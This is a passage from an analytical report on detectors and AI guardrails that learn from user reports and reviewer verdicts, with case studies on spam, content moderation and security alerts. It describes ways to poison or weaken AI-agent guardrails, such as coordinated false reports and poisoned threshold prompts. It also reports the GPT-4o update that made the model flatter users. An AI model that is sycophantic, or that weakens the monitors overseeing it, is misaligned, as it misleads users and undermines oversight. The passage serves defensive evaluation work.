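| Reviewers give each alarm less care | Tested in other settings, without an attacker |
| Reviewers ignore, exclude or loosen | Common in ordinary work, but not tested as a response to a flood |
| A later attack gets through because of this | Simulated by Huang and Zhu, otherwise assumed |

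The earlier experiments on habituation and on Anthropic's testers support the second step indirectly. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites other research in which frequent false alarms made operators perform worse, but adds that researchers have published few quantitative experiments on security analysts. A deliberate flood of false alarms may instead make staff look harder at first, if they realise that somebody is causing it.

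The best evidence for the third step is the build-up of exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found in the public Sigma rules. Exclusions last so long that an attacker who provoked one could wait months or years before using it. But as far as anyone knows, the rules' maintainers were responding to ordinary software, not to an attacker's flood of false alarms.

*RedHerring Attack* (2025) concerns text classifiers, such as hate speech filters, that have a second detector to warn moderators when somebody may be trying to fool the filter. The attack makes the second detector raise false warnings while the filter continues to classify correctly. It is meant to make moderators lose trust in the warnings after they repeatedly find nothing wrong, and the company may eventually stop using them. The experiment did not measure this loss of trust.

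### When a flood becomes training data

Snort's rules didn't change when an administrator dismissed an alarm. But if a detector learns from its reviewers, flooding them with false alarms can also poison the detector, because each false alarm they dismiss becomes a training example.

Sophos's alert-sorting system relies on how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past 30 days. Suppose analysts investigated 4 of the last 100 alerts of one kind at one customer, or 4%. An intruder then sets off 1,900 more, all harmless, and the analysts close every one. The investigation rate falls to 0.2%, and the system may start closing such alerts before anyone sees them. A real attack that produces the same kind of alert could then go unseen until the false alarms drop out of the 30-day record.

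This attack is hypothetical, and several features of the real system would make it harder. The system's decisions depend partly on how often analysts investigated alerts about the particular user or machine, and analysts check a sample of the alerts it closes. A sudden jump from 100 alerts to 2,000 would probably also attract attention. But checking the analysts' accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack, because all 1,900 extra alarms were false and the analysts were right to close them.

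## Reported cases from email and content moderation

Poisoning a detector through its alert records is so far hypothetical, but people have tried similar things on Gmail and Facebook. Both services take judgements from their users, some of whom are spammers or want to silence somebody.

### Who supplies the labels

Mail users reject a message that the filter let through by clicking "report spam", and approve one that it flagged by clicking "not spam". Spam reports are especially valuable because they label some of the filter's misses, which eases the selective labels problem. But anyone, including a spammer, can open an account and label messages.

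On social media, a report usually goes to a moderator first. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, says that software removes most of the violating content automatically and picks other items for human moderators, who also review posts that users have reported. The moderators' decisions often help to train such software, according to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study by the Danish government centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

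Some human decisions take effect without retraining the detector. Facebook's software compares new posts with content that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and typically removes exact or near-exact copies. If Meta rejects a harmless picture by mistake, the software can remove every copy of it. Similarly, a mistaken exclusion lets through every attack that matches it.

If a user successfully appeals a removal, the platform gets a corrected label. It could retrain on that label, but published appeal figures don't show whether it does.

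| Signal | Who sends it | What it covers | How easily people can coordinate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User report | Anyone with an account | Anything users can see, flagged or not | Easily, since accounts are cheap |
| Moderator's decision | Staff or contractors | Items that software or users pick out | Hard to do directly, but a crowd can influence what moderators see |
| Appeal | Mostly people whose content or account the platform restricted | Restrictions that somebody contests | Harder, since people mostly contest decisions about themselves |

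People also appeal mostly when their posts are removed, since a scammer has no reason to complain about an advertisement that stays up. A detector that learned only from successful appeals would flag less and less.

### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Elie Bursztein, who led research on online abuse at Google, gives the main account of manipulated mail reports. He writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

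The spammers wanted the filter to learn that their messages were legitimate. Only an account that received a message can approve it, so they presumably sent spam to accounts they controlled. This attack requires false labels, unlike the SpamBayes experiments of Nelson and colleagues, in which correctly labelled messages were enough to poison the filter.

Bursztein doesn't report that any of the four attempts changed what Gmail let through. The article doesn't give the number of false reports or the error rates before and after the attempts, so it is evidence of attempts, not of a lasting change in the classifier. Even a successful shift might have let little spam through, because Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks reputation.

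The count of four also includes only the large attempts that Google noticed. Google might have missed a group that added its false approvals slowly, as in the "Boiling Frog" attack on network traffic.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users can supply. If 1,000 accounts each approve 1,000 spam messages, the filter receives a million false labels. If the filter learns from at most ten labels per account, those accounts supply only 10,000, and the spammers need 100,000 accounts to supply a million. This makes the attack more expensive but not impossible. Bursztein notes that such limits are common across the industry and have helped create a black market in accounts.

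Attackers also use feedback to make a system act against legitimate content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push the CNN app down in Google's and Apple's app stores. Other attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's posts, hoping that the platform will punish those people or lose track of who bought the other fake likes. Bursztein advises never letting feedback trigger a penalty without first checking whether it is authentic and combining it with other signals.

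### Mass reporting on Facebook

Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting system to get accounts or content wrongly taken down, typically to silence people. Meta (2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Its members submitted hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets. They relied mainly on real accounts and duplicates of them, so searching only for fake accounts would have missed much of the network.

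Meta (2022) removed a network in Russia that repeatedly reported people there and in Ukraine for made-up violations. Later that year, Meta (2022) announced that it had removed a mass-reporting network in Indonesia. Meta (2023) found an operation in Bolivia, linked to the government and the ruling party, that mass-reported the opposition and used fake accounts.

In these cases, Meta observed the false complaints and the coordination behind them. It hasn't shown that the complaints changed its classifiers, but they could if moderators wrongly upheld some of them and those decisions became training data.

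Sending many copies of the same complaint may not achieve much. When people in the EU notify Facebook of content they consider illegal, a person reviews the notice, and duplicates get the same decision as the original. An attacker can do better by reporting many different posts. If moderators wrongly remove 1% of the harmless posts they review (an invented figure) and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who reports 100 of a critic's harmless posts has a 63% chance of getting at least one removed.

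Platforms can also give more weight to reports from senders with a record of expertise. Under the DSA, national regulators appoint "trusted flaggers", whose notices get priority. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed or restricted content after 19% of about 654,000 notices from ordinary users and 79% of 401 notices from trusted flaggers. The 79% figure is too high because it leaves out 339 trusted-flagger reports that Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram after a technical fault. None of those reports led to a removal, and if all of them concerned Facebook, the share falls to 43%.

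Cases like these show that political groups as well as spammers manipulate reports. They can't show how often this happens, because they include only the campaigns that a company discovered and chose to disclose. They also can't show how much harm it does, which would require knowing how many people wrongly lost posts or accounts, for how long, and how many of the false labels a classifier learned.

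### What platforms report about their own errors

The best public source on routine errors is the DSA reports, which the European Commission says must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Platforms have used a common format since July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first set of figures, for the second half of 2025. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions not to flag an item.

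These three measures also determine how common harmful items were in whatever set the platform tested. Every error is either a miss or a false alarm, so

harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share of tested items |
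|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when harm is rare, as in Axelsson's example. YouTube reports that its automated moderation finds only about one harmful item in 700 and is still 98.9% accurate.

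Software or users had probably already flagged the items TikTok tested, because 96% of ordinary uploads can't be harmful. Recall measured on such a set leaves out the harmful posts that nobody suspected, so TikTok's far higher recall can't be compared with Facebook's 52%. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because that precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 89%. They may be averages over different countries or tools.

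Trujillo and colleagues found problems in all eight platforms' reporting and advise caution in using the data. YouTube, for example, reported about 30 million actions it took against users' content on its own initiative, but the EU's public database of individual decisions contains only about 170,000 of them.

Meta's worldwide error rate depends heavily on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People post hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) measures errors against enforcement actions instead. It gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in 12 was wrong.

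Measurements can also drift when reviewers start labelling differently. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled the samples used for the estimate. An operator who treated the rise as real might have tightened a detector unnecessarily.

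### Why reversals count only contested errors

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions, because people choose whether to appeal, and those who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to do so.

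Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of the people with a wrongly removed post appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform gets 20 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 53% of them, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. If appealing becomes easier and the two shares rise to 40% and 10%, the platform gets 40 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones, and the reversal rate falls to 31%. The platform then corrects twice as many wrongful removals, even though the detector's error rate is still 10%.

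*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported on 4 December that Meta had agreed to make reporting content easier on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, which spares it a possible fine. The commitments also cover complaints about Meta's own decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If more people appeal as a result, Meta's reversal rate could rise or fall even if its detectors stay the same.

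In the Danish study, reversal rates for the second half of 2025 were 69% for LinkedIn, 46% for TikTok, 40% for Instagram, 30% for Facebook, 28% for Pinterest, 27% for YouTube, 12% for Snapchat and 6% for X. The rate for X is low mainly because three out of four complaints never reached a decision. Among those that did, X reversed about a quarter, close to YouTube's rate.

The number of reversals can still provide a rough check on the error rates that platforms report. Instagram received about 8.5 million complaints in those six months and reversed some 3.4 million decisions, equal to 6% of the roughly 56 million actions it took on its own initiative under its terms of service. Its published precision of 97% corresponds to an error rate of only 3%, and many people with a valid complaint presumably never made one. The comparison is loose because the precision covers only automated decisions,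 some complaints may concern other kinds of decision, and a platform may restore a post out of leniency. But Instagram's true error rate could well be higher than its published precision implies.

An appeal corrects a detector only if the second judgement is better than the first. The median complaint to Instagram took 12 minutes to resolve, compared with more than four days at X. It is unclear from the reports whether people or software decided these complaints. If software trained on the same labels handles the appeals, it may repeat the original mistakes.

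Bodies outside the platforms provide a more independent check. Out-of-court bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts disputes about harmful content that a platform left up, so its rulings can correct misses as well as false alarms (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, 2026). But these cases are even more selected than internal appeals, and far too few to retrain a detector that makes millions of decisions a month.

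Appeals matter more as platforms use fewer moderators. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. For the roughly 98 million automatic removals, an appeal was probably the owner's best chance of getting a person to look at the post.

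### A chat model that learned from thumbs-up

Approvals can also shift a system's behaviour when nobody is trying to manipulate it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

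OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. The score combines several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

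The thumbs data was only one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used its memory of past conversations and included more recent data. OpenAI thinks that changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the harm in combination. It didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial relied on users' reactions, as the new training signal did, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. An operator who retrains a detector on reviewers' decisions and then judges it by how often reviewers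 agree with it has the same problem.

GPT-4o is a chat model, and a thumbs-up means that a user liked its answer, not that they checked a flagged item and found it safe. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how quickly a detector's recall would fall. A model rewarded for approval can also find new ways to get it, whereas a detector trained on verdicts as labels copies its reviewers' mistakes. This makes the case most relevant to detectors that developers tune directly for user satisfaction. Users in a hurry may be most satisfied with a detector that rarely interrupts them.

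Users noticed the change in GPT-4o within days because the flattery was in the answers they were reading. If a detector learned to raise fewer alerts because users preferred that, they would notice only that it had become less annoying.

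## Tests of safeguards for detectors that learn from feedback

Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o, OpenAI ran a trial that relied on users' reactions, which had also partly guided the model's training. Safeguards for detectors have the same weakness if they rely on the verdicts they are meant to check. Some systems wait for several reports before acting, some test each update before it goes live, and some choose more carefully what people review. Operators of all these systems still need a separate way to find out what the detector misses.

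### Waiting for more than one report

LiSA, a system by Kim and colleagues, works alongside a fixed guardrail (a detector that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions). At the end of each day, a larger language model turns the mistakes users reported into at most three general written rules. The guardrail receives the relevant rules as extra text when it judges later cases.

One mistaken report could produce a rule that spoils many decisions, so LiSA estimates how reliable each rule is. It counts the reports that support the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c). It starts by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution once the reports are in. LiSA then takes the 5% quantile of this distribution, a cautious figure that the true reliability exceeds with 95% probability. If no report contradicts the rule,

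lower bound = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 |

A simple percentage would score a rule at 100% whether it had one supporting report or ten. By default, LiSA uses a rule only if its lower bound is at least 0.55, which takes five unanimous reports. This is a fairly low bar, since the mathematical guarantee is only that a rule that passes should be wrong no more than half the time on average.

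Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful requests. The table shows the average F1 score on separate cases at the end of the simulations.

| Version | All reports correct | 20% of reports flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with no learned rules | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| LiSA without the reliability test | 0.959 | 0.854 |

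The reliability test hardly mattered when every report was correct, but it prevented more than half of the loss when some were flipped to be wrong. Judging rules by the percentage of supporting reports alone gave 0.883 with the flipped reports, so taking the number of reports into account helped.

The simulation flipped each report at random, independently of the others. If 20% of reports are wrong, the chance that five reports about the same thing are all wrong is about 0.03%. But a spammer with five accounts can file five matching false reports at any time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, but they didn't simulate this.

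The simulated users also complained only when the guardrail had made a mistake. There are two labels, so flipping a correction gives back the guardrail's wrong answer. The test therefore never includes complaints about correct decisions, which are the errors that a safety detector most needs protection from. Examples are a spammer clicking "not spam" and a reviewer approving a command that the detector rightly blocked.

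The way LiSA counts support makes a coordinated campaign easier. LiSA puts all of a day's reports in one group, and every report in the group with the same label as a new rule counts as support for that rule, even if the report was about something else. Ten "allow" reports in one day can therefore give a new "allow" rule a lower bound of 0.76 before the guardrail has used it. Counting support only from different people on different days would make such a campaign harder.

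LiSA also writes narrow rules where similar cases have opposite labels, and these rules skip the reliability test. Removing them lowered F1 with correct reports from 0.962 to 0.931. But one false report close to a correct one is enough to create such a rule. The guardrail receives the counts alongside each narrow rule and may discount the rule, but it isn't required to.

### Testing an update before it goes live

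A gate compares an updated detector with the old one on labelled cases that neither has trained on, and rejects the update if the new detector does too much worse. One of the SpamBayes defences did this for single messages, and newer systems do it for whole updates.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a gate for classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's exchanges are safe. The classifier stays unchanged, and a small added model reads its internal activity, estimates the probability that each verdict is wrong, and reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. A monitor tracks these estimates without labels and raises an alarm if they change for the worse.

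After an alarm, the operator collects 300 labels and updates the small model. The update goes live if it passes a test on 300 other labelled items. It passes if recall is at most five points lower than before the drift and the share of harmless items blocked is at most five points higher. If the update fails, the operator can add more labels and try again, up to four attempts in all. If all four fail, the remaining option is to retrain the classifier itself.

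Sandoval and Topcu tested this in 100 simulated episodes, mixing a new kind of harm into ordinary traffic in each. An update passed the gate in 79 episodes. Allowing thousands of labels raised the number to just 87, so a shortage of labels explains only some of the failures.

Recall on the test items rose in only 44 of the 79 updates that passed the gate. The standard error on recall was 3 to 7 points, about the size of the permitted loss. If an update really lowers recall by eight points and the standard error is five points, it would still pass a five-point limit about 27% of the time, and repeated attempts give a bad update more chances to pass.

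The alarm is poorly suited to rare threats. Half of the alarms came only after the new attack made up at least 11.5% of traffic. In the running example of a coding agent, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, so this monitor would probably never detect a new attack.

Another experiment ran five sequences of several attacks each. Each time an update passed, the monitor added the latest attack to the traffic it treats as normal. Two of the sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm. Without an alarm nobody collects labels, so the operator can't tell whether that attack was doing damage. In these experiments, a language model supplied the labels, and none of the simulated attackers tried to fool the system.

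### Six rounds in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate in daily use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. When staff confirm that a new kind of attack is getting past the company's guardrail, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models generate roughly 4,000 similar conversations, both harmful and harmless, and the system keeps those most useful for training. It then trains a fresh model on the data kept from every round so far.

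The new model goes live if it has an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and hasn't lost more than five points on any earlier threat. Otherwise the system trains it further or generates new data. If that fails twice, staff take over.

| Round | New threat | F1 before its round | F1 after its round | F1 after round six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
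| 2 | Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Requests disguised as role play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 | Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The scores straight after each round had to be high, because a model scoring below 95 wouldn't have gone live. The last column is better evidence. It shows that no score for an earlier threat fell by as much as one point in any round, probably because the system keeps its old training data.

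The gate would have allowed much larger losses, because it compares each model only with the one before. The score on the first threat could have fallen five points in each of the next five rounds, or 25 in total. Also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier score would prevent such a gradual decline.

A high F1 score on a test set with many harmful items is also a poor guide to precision in use. After the gambling round, the model caught 98.9% of the harmful test items and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and those rates held, only about 6% of alerts would be correct. Ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than the test items, so the true figure may be higher.

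Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, all except an attack in a language with little training data. It took 16 to 24 hours for each of the six successes that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. But the system can fix only failures that have been found. Staff or customers report some, and an automatic search looks for groups of at least 30 unusual conversations. An attacker who sends five messages a month may never produce such a group.

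Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly because it should make the system hard to poison, though they didn't test this. Uber goes further and never lets feedback change the live policy automatically, according to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). A proposed change has to pass tests on clear-cut cases, known attacks and a sample of real traffic. After a person reviews it, the change runs alongside the live policy without affecting users, then goes live for a limited group.

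Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source and never splits variants of the same attack between the examples used to write a change and those used to test it. Otherwise, a change could pass simply because it was tested on variants of the attacks it was written for. Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests and allows less than 2% of the requests it should block. They don't compare it with a version that lacks these steps, so we can't tell how much each step contributes.

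### Resetting a threshold without new labels

The detectors that Shire and Kim studied can raise far more false alarms, or far fewer, after an update to the language model they read. After an update of a Mistral language model, false alarms fell by roughly 95%, but the detector's recall also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who counted only false alarms would have thought the detector had improved. The AUC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973), as in the hospital simulations.

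A threshold reset needs no new labels. The operator scores 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and sets the threshold so that only ten of them score at or above it. This corrected the false positive rate in all nine tests.

This method is vulnerable because only ten prompts determine the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten of the stored prompts with very high-scoring harmful ones, their scores become the ten highest, and the threshold rises to the lowest of them. Nearly all other harmful prompts then score too low to raise an alert. In some of the tests, five poisoned prompts were enough to lower recall by ten points.

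Careless reviewers could do the same damage without an attacker if an operator built the harmless set from alerts that reviewers approved. In the earlier example, which borrowed Anthropic's figures, about 16% of those approvals were wrong. The wrongly approved actions would also tend to have high scores, since the detector had flagged them. A much safer source is a set of carefully checked prompts that nobody can add to without a review.

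### Choosing what people review

Analysts can label only a few items, so the choice of items matters. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that monitors the scores of a security-alert detector and sends analysts a small batch to label when the scores shift suddenly. Half of the batch has scores close to the threshold, where the detector is least certain, and the other half has the highest scores, where real attacks are most likely. Once the system has at least 32 labels, it adds a few decision trees to the detector.

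The researchers ran PACT on two public collections of security records, AIT-ADS and BOTSv1. They compared it with a detector that never changed, an unchanged detector with a higher threshold, and a detector that learned from randomly chosen items after each shift.

| Data and method | False alarms per million harmless items | Average recall | Attack items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS, unchanged | 9,532 | 82.4% | 41 |
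| AIT-ADS, PACT | 5,467 | 72.2% | 45 |
| AIT-ADS, random items | 16,590 | 82.4% | 37 |
| AIT-ADS, higher threshold | 536 | 69.7% | 319 |
| BOTSv1, unchanged | 27,023 | 89.1% | 3,280 |
| BOTSv1, PACT | 21,271 | 89.1% | 3,280 |
| BOTSv1, random items | 999,455 | 100% | 0 |
| BOTSv1, higher threshold | 28 | 33.7% | 22,273 |

On AIT-ADS, PACT cut false alarms by 43% but lowered recall by ten points, even though it missed only four more items. The researchers calculated recall separately for each stretch of 10,000 items that contained an attack, then averaged the results, so a miss lowered the average much more in a stretch with few attack items. PACT's misses were therefore probably concentrated in those stretches, and a quiet intruder may leave only one or two signs of an attack.

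On BOTSv1, PACT cut false alarms by 21% and missed the same number of attack items as the unchanged detector. The attack lasted only 47 minutes in 29 days of records, and most of PACT's updates occurred outside that period, so this result gives little information about how the updates affect recall.

After learning from random items on BOTSv1, the detector flagged almost every harmless item. Ndichu and colleagues think the random items taught it too little about cases near the threshold. The threshold may also have contributed. It was about 0.000006, and the researchers left it there after each update, so even a small general rise in the scores would have pushed everything over it. Resetting the threshold might have helped, but they didn't test that. Random items can still be the right sample for measuring errors, even when they are poor training material for small updates.

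The simulated analysts never made a mistake. Mistakes by real analysts would matter a great deal because the system updates on as few as 32 labels, so four wrong approvals could make up an eighth of the new data.

### Learning when to ask an analyst

Another approach is to train the system to recognise when an alert needs an analyst's review. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model grades each alert from "normal" to "critical". A second model either accepts the grade or passes the alert to an analyst, and is trained with points. When it passes on an alert, it gains between one and nine points if the analyst changes the grade, with the most for an alert that turns out to be critical, and loses five if the analyst keeps the grade. It gets no points for accepting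 a grade.

On the public dataset UNSW-NB15, the first model graded 84% of critical alerts correctly. With the second model and the analyst, this share rose to 98%. On another dataset, CICIDS2017, it rose from 62% to 100%, but only for the alerts that the second model got to. The simulated analyst ran out of time, so 205 of the 553 critical alerts kept their original grades. With those included, about 86% of critical alerts ended up with the right grade.

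The simulated analyst used the datasets' answer keys, so it graded every alert it reviewed correctly. This accounts for much of the gain, and the test therefore avoids a problem with the points system. The second model loses five points each time a tired analyst accepts the machine's grade without looking. The model would learn to stop requesting reviews, as if the machine had been right, so automation bias would reduce the number of alerts reviewed.

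The system also stores every grade an analyst gives and applies it automatically to later alerts with the same features. A mistaken "normal" grade therefore works like an exclusion. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest clearing out old entries after retraining the first model, but they neither retrained it nor cleared any entries during the 12 simulated weeks. An expiry date on stored grades would limit how long a mistake lasts, but it would have the same drawbacks as expiring exclusions.

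### Random audits of unflagged items

The items most useful for training a detector are a poor sample for measuring its recall. PACT doesn't normally send items with very low scores for review, so confident misses go uncorrected. In a random audit, every unflagged item has the same chance of review, whatever its score.

The difficulty is the amount of reading required. In the running example, the classifier catches 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000, so auditors would have to read about 58,500 unflagged actions to find ten misses.

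Even ten misses give only a rough estimate of recall. Chance typically shifts a count of ten by about three (its square root), so the estimate would usually fall between about 79% and 88%.

A small audit can find no misses even when a detector misses many dangers. If a random sample of n unflagged actions contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For a sample of 3,000, that is 10 misses in every 10,000 unflagged actions. If the detector caught 8.3 dangers for every 10 it missed, its recall would be only 45%. These figures also assume that the auditors recognise every danger they read, which few of Anthropic's paid testers did.

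### Weighted audits

Operators can reduce the cost by auditing risky kinds of item more often, as long as they record how likely each item was to enter the sample. If an item had probability π of selection, a miss found there stands for 1/π misses:

estimated misses = the sum of 1/π over all the misses found

Suppose an operator audits 1 in 20 unflagged commands that delete something or send data elsewhere, and 1 in 200 of the other unflagged commands. If the operator finds six misses in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 6 × 20 + 1 × 200 = 320 misses.

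Weighting failed in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' fraud study, where investigators had picked the transactions that looked most suspicious. In a planned audit, by contrast, the operator sets the selection probabilities in advance, and every item has some chance of selection. But in this example, a single miss found in the low-risk group accounts for 200 of the estimated 320 misses. If the audit had not found it, the estimate would have been 120.

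At Uber, a stronger model does some of the review by labeling real interactions without seeing the guardrail's decisions. People then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. They include the sample because two language models may well make the same mistake, which checking only the disagreements would never reveal. Pal and colleagues also warn that neither the share of requests blocked nor the number of disagreements is an error rate.

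### Planted test cases

It takes much less work to send the detector dangerous items with known labels and count how many it catches. If it catches 83 of 100, the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100), or about 4 percentage points. Random audits would need about 58,500 reviews to reach roughly the same precision, while this test needs none because the labels are already known. Anthropic used planted commands to test people in the same way.

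Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls an update to the language model and uses it to lower the detector's scores for one category of harm. The attack worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts. Neither the AUC nor a check based on harmless prompts revealed it, but a planted set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught every successful attack. However, Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks, and did not test it against an attacker who was trying to evade it.

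Testing each category separately helped, since an average can hide a large loss in one category. Separate tests require more planted cases. If 100 cases cover ten kinds of attack equally, each kind has only ten, and the standard error for each is about 12 points.

The standard error doesn't include the largest possible error. Suppose the planted cases are all familiar attacks, and the detector catches 83% of them. Suppose also that half of the attacks in real use are of a new kind, and that the detector catches only 10% of these, the same share of AutoDAN attacks that Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector caught. True recall is then 46.5%, but the test still gives 83%. A random audit also counts new attacks, if the auditors can recognise them.

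Gates have the same limitation. At the running example's base rate, a random sample of 300 actions would contain a dangerous one less than a third of the time, so a test of recall has to use dangerous examples that somebody collected or wrote. The test can show that the updated detector still catches those examples, but not that it catches others.

Testers also have to keep planted cases out of the detector's training data. If a reviewer approves a planted command and the approval becomes a training label, the test itself makes the detector worse. Reviewers who see many planted threats may also catch more than they normally would, because threats are no longer rare for them.

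Misses found in audits or customers' complaints make good new test cases because they show what current attacks look like. But a test set made up only of past misses would understate recall, so the operator needs to report results for those cases separately.
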